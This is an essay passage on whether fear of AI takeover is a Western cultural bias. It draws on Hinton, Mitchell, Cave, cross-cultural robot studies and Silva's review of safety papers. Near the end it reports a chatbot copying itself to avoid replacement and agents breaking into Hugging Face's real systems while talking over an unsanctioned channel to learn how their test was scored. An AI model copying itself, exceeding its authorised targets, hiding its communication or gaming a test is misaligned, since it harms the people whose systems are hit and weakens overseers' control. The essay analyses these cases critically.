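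The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell makes a more serious objection in the Quanta Magazine essay. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the magazine that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to set itself subgoals will realise that it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it. Mitchell answers that people don't behave this way, since someone fetching a cup of coffee doesn't first try to gather the world's resources and make sure nobody can stop her.

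Mitchell's example shows that pursuing a goal need not lead to seeking power. But the person fetching coffee also cares about her friends, the law and her other plans, and extra resources would hardly help her get the coffee. The argument is about a machine that lacks those other concerns and has a goal that more resources would help it achieve. So the dispute is partly an engineering question about how narrow the goals of real systems will be.

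Mitchell also cites the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, who thinks that people model their fantasies of AI on corporations that pursue shareholder value regardless of the consequences. He may well be right about where the fantasies come from. But corporations are also an example for the other side, because they can do great harm by pursuing a narrow goal even though they have no minds of their own.

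Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist, told the magazine that only a system that has to keep itself in existence, as a living cell does, can care about anything. He imagines a robot that loses skills it doesn't use but overheats when it uses them. If asked to do a job, it might suggest doing it tomorrow. Survival would be its most basic concern, never just a step towards someone else's goal. If Di Paolo is right, today's language models care about nothing, and anyone who credits them with a survival instinct is wrong. But the website program can choose the plan with the highest score without caring about anything.

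Some academic authors do make the assumption that critics attack. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI existential risk and found that a considerable share tied loss of control to consciousness, self-awareness or similar mental states. Authors tended to assume that machines would acquire such states, without showing how. The review covered articles in two academic databases, so it excluded the books and blog posts that the reviewers acknowledge dominate the debate.

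The assumption also appears outside the West. Zhao Tingyang, who draws on the *Book of Changes*, made self-awareness the condition for a machine to escape human control.

### Rival histories of the fear

Ito recalls a meeting in the late 1980s at which a Japanese professor said Japan had succeeded with robots because of Shinto, in which spirits live in rocks, tools and homes as well as in people. The professor showed a picture of a factory robot that wore a cap and had a name. Ito also notes that American slaveholders argued over whether Christianity would make enslaved people easier or harder to control, and he wonders whether the old fear of being overthrown by the oppressed now feeds the fear of robots. According to e-flux's *Do Androids Dream of AGI?*, the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon similarly thought that people fear robots because they only know how to treat machines as slaves.

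*The Problem with Intelligence* (Cave, 2020) gives the best-documented history, which concerns the idea of intelligence. Aristotle argued that people who lack reason are slaves by nature. From the seventeenth century, Europeans used similar claims to justify conquest and enslavement. During the First World War, American psychologists gave intelligence tests to 1.75 million army recruits. One of the psychologists, Carl Brigham, used the results to rank races and later admitted that his analysis was baseless. Cave suggests that equating intelligence with dominance encourages fear of superintelligence. Someone who believes that the most intelligent should rule has reason to worry about anything more intelligent than they are.

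These histories don't combine into one explanation. According to Cave, Christianity led Europeans for many centuries to value virtues such as piety above mental ability, so it should have weakened the link between intelligence and rule. The Taipei Times (2023) traces the fear to Darwin's theory, which implied that something superior might replace humanity. *Culture in the Code* (2026) traces it to Greek myths about Pandora and the bronze giant Talos. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* describes it as a version of the Christian end times, in which the faithful upload their minds and everyone else suffers the robot apocalypse. *Lemoine Syndrome* attributes it to an evolved habit of attributing minds to things, which would make the fear human and not especially Western.

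Samuel Butler's 1863 letter could support several of these accounts. He applied Darwin's theory to machines while living in a British colony. The Wire's *Thinking Intelligently About Machine Intelligence* quotes his prediction that people would find themselves "the inferior race". The letter alone doesn't show how much he owed to Darwin and how much to the colony.

National polls don't fit any of the explanations well. Spain and the United States share a Christian past, yet Spaniards are far more likely than Americans to expect AI's benefits to outweigh its drawbacks. Slavery was legal in Brazil until 1888, but polls give conflicting results on whether Brazilians are unusually worried. Ireland had no plantation slavery at home, but its people are among the most nervous about AI. These polls measured general unease about AI, so they are only a rough test of theories about the fear of being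 overthrown.

### Attitudes to robots in Asia and the West

Osamu Tezuka, who created the cartoon robot Astro Boy, said Japan showed no resistance to robots, "simply quiet acceptance". Psychologists have tested such claims, with mixed results. The table lists the comparisons of attitudes to robots discussed in *Cultural Differences in People's Reactions and Applications of Robots* (Yam, Tan and colleagues, 2023), a review of the research on robots and algorithms.

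| Study | People compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bartneck and colleagues, 2007 | Eastern and Western participants | Eastern participants did not react more positively; the result went the other way |
| Han and colleagues, 2009 | Parents in Spain, South Korea and Japan | Spanish parents were the most negative about teaching robots, and Korean parents resisted them least |
| MacDorman and colleagues, 2009 | Japanese and Americans | Both groups preferred people to robots and associated robots more strongly with weapons, the Americans slightly more so |
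| Li and colleagues, 2010 | Germans, Chinese and Koreans | Germans liked and trusted social robots less |
| Haring and colleagues, 2014 | Japanese and Europeans | The two groups had similar attitudes and a similar level of fear |

Yam and colleagues still think that Asians are generally more accepting of machines. They propose three reasons: a history of belief in spirits that inhabit things, friendlier robots in the media, and more contact with real robots. They admit that most of these are untested. The third looks doubtful for Japan, because Haring's Japanese participants had less personal contact with robots than the Europeans did, though they had seen more of them on television and in comics. Contact can also disappoint people. Bartneck and colleagues suggested that experience may have taught Japanese participants what robots can't do.

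None of these results is about a machine that people cannot stop, and someone can enjoy a robot dog and still accept every step of the control argument.

In *Uncanny Valets*, the historian of science Amanda Rees argues that the contrast between East and West may come partly from what people in each region assume about the other. Europeans long associated automata with the East. Around 807, the caliph of Baghdad sent Charlemagne a water clock with moving knights, which amazed his court. Rees thinks the Western fear of losing one's individuality to automation also reflects an old stereotype of Eastern societies as bureaucratic and controlling.

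Rees attributes Asian enthusiasm partly to recent history. After the Second World War, economic growth and cultural confidence in countries such as Japan were closely tied to automation, and firms there retrained workers whom robots replaced. She also notes that a Japanese roboticist, Masahiro Mori, first described the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel at a machine that looks almost human. This suggests that Shinto did not remove all discomfort with lifelike machines in Japan.

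African worries are different again. *Cultural and Regional Influences on Global AI Apprehension* (2026) connects them with the colonial past and describes fears of depending on Western technology and of losing low-skilled jobs. In Mindplex's *The West is Afraid of Robots*, an Ethiopian writer finds it hard to understand an obsession with abstract apocalypses while people suffer now. Both sources are good evidence that priorities differ, but they don't reveal a flaw in the control argument.

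China is the clearest counterexample to the third premise. Song described Chinese philosophers as calm, yet Zhao wants a ban on self-reflecting machines and Xi Jinping has called for measures against loss of control. A defender of the premise can answer that the Chinese imported this worry, and the evidence mostly supports that. But if engineers in Beijing who grew up without a Christian or slave-owning past find the argument for AI risk convincing, its appeal doesn't depend on having such a past. The defender would then have to claim that the Western assumptions arrived with the argument, perhaps through Hollywood films. This is possible, but it makes the premise very hard to test, because anyone who worries about AI could count as westernised.

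### What an idea's origin can show

The fourth premise is that the risk isn't real because of where the fear came from. This is the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim by its origin instead of by the reasons for it. For example, Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" and believed that the poor were poor because they were intellectually inferior, but that doesn't weaken his objection to Tylor's count of marriage customs. Cave likewise says that the ugly history of intelligence testing does not discredit the whole science.

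A similar argument would also discredit the critics' view. Ito published his essay through an American university, and Cave works at Cambridge. *On the Perils, Promises and Paranoia of AI*, a Singapore government page from the Centre for Strategic Futures, repeats the point that people have used intelligence to excuse domination. The critique may also have spread from the West, but that is no reason to reject it.

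An idea's origin does matter when someone has no other grounds for believing it. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, records two speakers who argue that fiction and culture, including a century of stories about robot takeovers, have conditioned the public to fear AI. If a person expects a takeover only because it feels like the natural next step, learning that the feeling comes from films should make her less confident. She still shouldn't conclude that no takeover will happen, since films aren't evidence for that either.

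Stories may also have influenced some expert opinions. Nobody can calculate how likely an advanced system is to resist correction, so researchers who put a number on it rely partly on intuition, which stories may have shaped. Critics therefore have a stronger case against confident probabilities of doom than against the control argument, whose steps anyone can examine.

Culture can also help create a danger. *Culture in the Code* cites the anthropologist Lucy Suchman on the "material effects of cultural conceptions", the idea that people build only what they can conceive. If Western engineers imagine intelligence as a single agent that pursues a goal with all available means, they may build machines that work that way. The risk would then be Western in origin but still real, even for people in countries that never shared the idea.

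### Which risks get attention

A better form of the critique is that arguments about existential risk lead people to overlook other dangers, whether or not those arguments are sound. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, tested this on 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, using a language model to classify each paper by subject and identify the harms mentioned in its title and abstract. Safety research grew from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of accepted papers and overtook research on AI ethics. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities.

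Part of this result follows from how the study defined its terms. It counted work on dangers such as misuse, misaligned goals and loss of control as safety, and usually counted work on social bias as ethics. Silva acknowledges this and adds a check that doesn't depend on the labels. Only 3 of the 254 papers that focused on race described racial harm in the vocabulary of safety. Some of the others found that safety measures, such as filters for toxic language, harm speakers of African American English, but they still described this as a problem of ethics. The study would still have missed any paper that discussed race only in its main text.

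Silva concludes that researchers separate catastrophe from bias by who is harmed rather than by how severe the harm is. But the counts would look much the same if researchers thought extinction was worse than discrimination because it would kill everyone, so they can't establish the motive Silva describes.

Only 28 of the safety papers in the study, or 1.3 per cent, dealt with keeping control of AI systems, deceptive behaviour, tests for dangerous capabilities or biological risks. Most concerned how models work inside, how to attack them and how to train them to behave. This suggests that fear of catastrophe has not taken over AI research. Company policies fit the critique better. Most leading developers' safety frameworks have no provision that takes effect when a model discriminates by race, although NVIDIA's and Cohere's do cover discrimination.

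Other critics focus on who benefits from attention to AI risk. Bareis and colleagues argue that companies promote talk of AGI to raise their value, and that a company is sure to attract attention if it warns that the AI it is building may escape control. Krikke adds that such warnings make it convenient to claim that only a few large firms or powerful states can be trusted with the technology. Both points are reasons to check a company's warnings against other evidence, but they don't show that the warnings are false, since a company can also profit from a true warning.

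Inherited stories may also make people worry too little about some kinds of loss of control. Butterick, in *Domination*, thinks these stories lead people to watch mainly for dangers they have met before. According to e-flux, popular fiction has taught audiences to fear the humanlike robot but hardly prepared them for faulty automated systems that officials put in charge. Wiener had that kind of danger in mind in 1960. A safety team that looked only for signs of hostility could miss a machine that pursued the wrong goal without showing any, so correcting this Western bias might give people more reason to worry about AI.

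### Evidence from what AI systems do

Critics have good reason to distrust some of the best-known stories about AI behaviour. In one, a chatbot that was about to be replaced copied itself to another server, which Hinton took as a sign that it didn't want to be shut down. Quanta Magazine checked the transcripts and found that the researchers had told the chatbot to advance renewable energy at all costs and that nothing else mattered. They then gave it an email explaining that the company was dropping this goal and describing how the chatbot might copy itself. The test shows that, with a great deal of prompting, the chatbot treated its own survival as a means to a goal that people had given it, but not that it had a survival instinct.

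An incident in July 2026 is harder to dismiss as a story. While OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a large group of AI agents, the agents broke into Hugging Face's real systems. OpenAI didn't work out that its agents were probably responsible until the attack was over. METR investigated and reported in August that hundreds of the agents had joined the attack, and that they had communicated through an unsanctioned message board when they were supposed to work in isolation. METR judged that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored.

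The incident counts against the fourth premise, because the break-in at Hugging Face was real whatever an observer's religion or history. The incident also supports the view that a machine can do harm without a will to dominate, since an interest in how a test was scored is enough to explain what the agents did. It gives some support to Wiener's point about speed as well, because OpenAI identified the attackers too late to interrupt them.

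It is much weaker evidence for the larger claims. OpenAI had given the agents a hacking task, though nobody had authorised that target. METR's account of their purpose gives no sign that they were trying to gain lasting power or avoid being shut down. People could still match or beat them at some intellectual work, and OpenAI was able to contain them. As in the Chinese tests of self-copying, stories in the training text could have influenced the agents' behaviour, but that would not reduce the harm to anyone whose systems they broke into.

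Krikke wrote that no AI has "permanently outgrown recoverable human oversight", and the incident doesn't contradict him, because people regained control. His statement is reassuring about current systems but less so about later ones, since according to the control argument, only machines that are faster or more capable than the people watching them would escape permanently.
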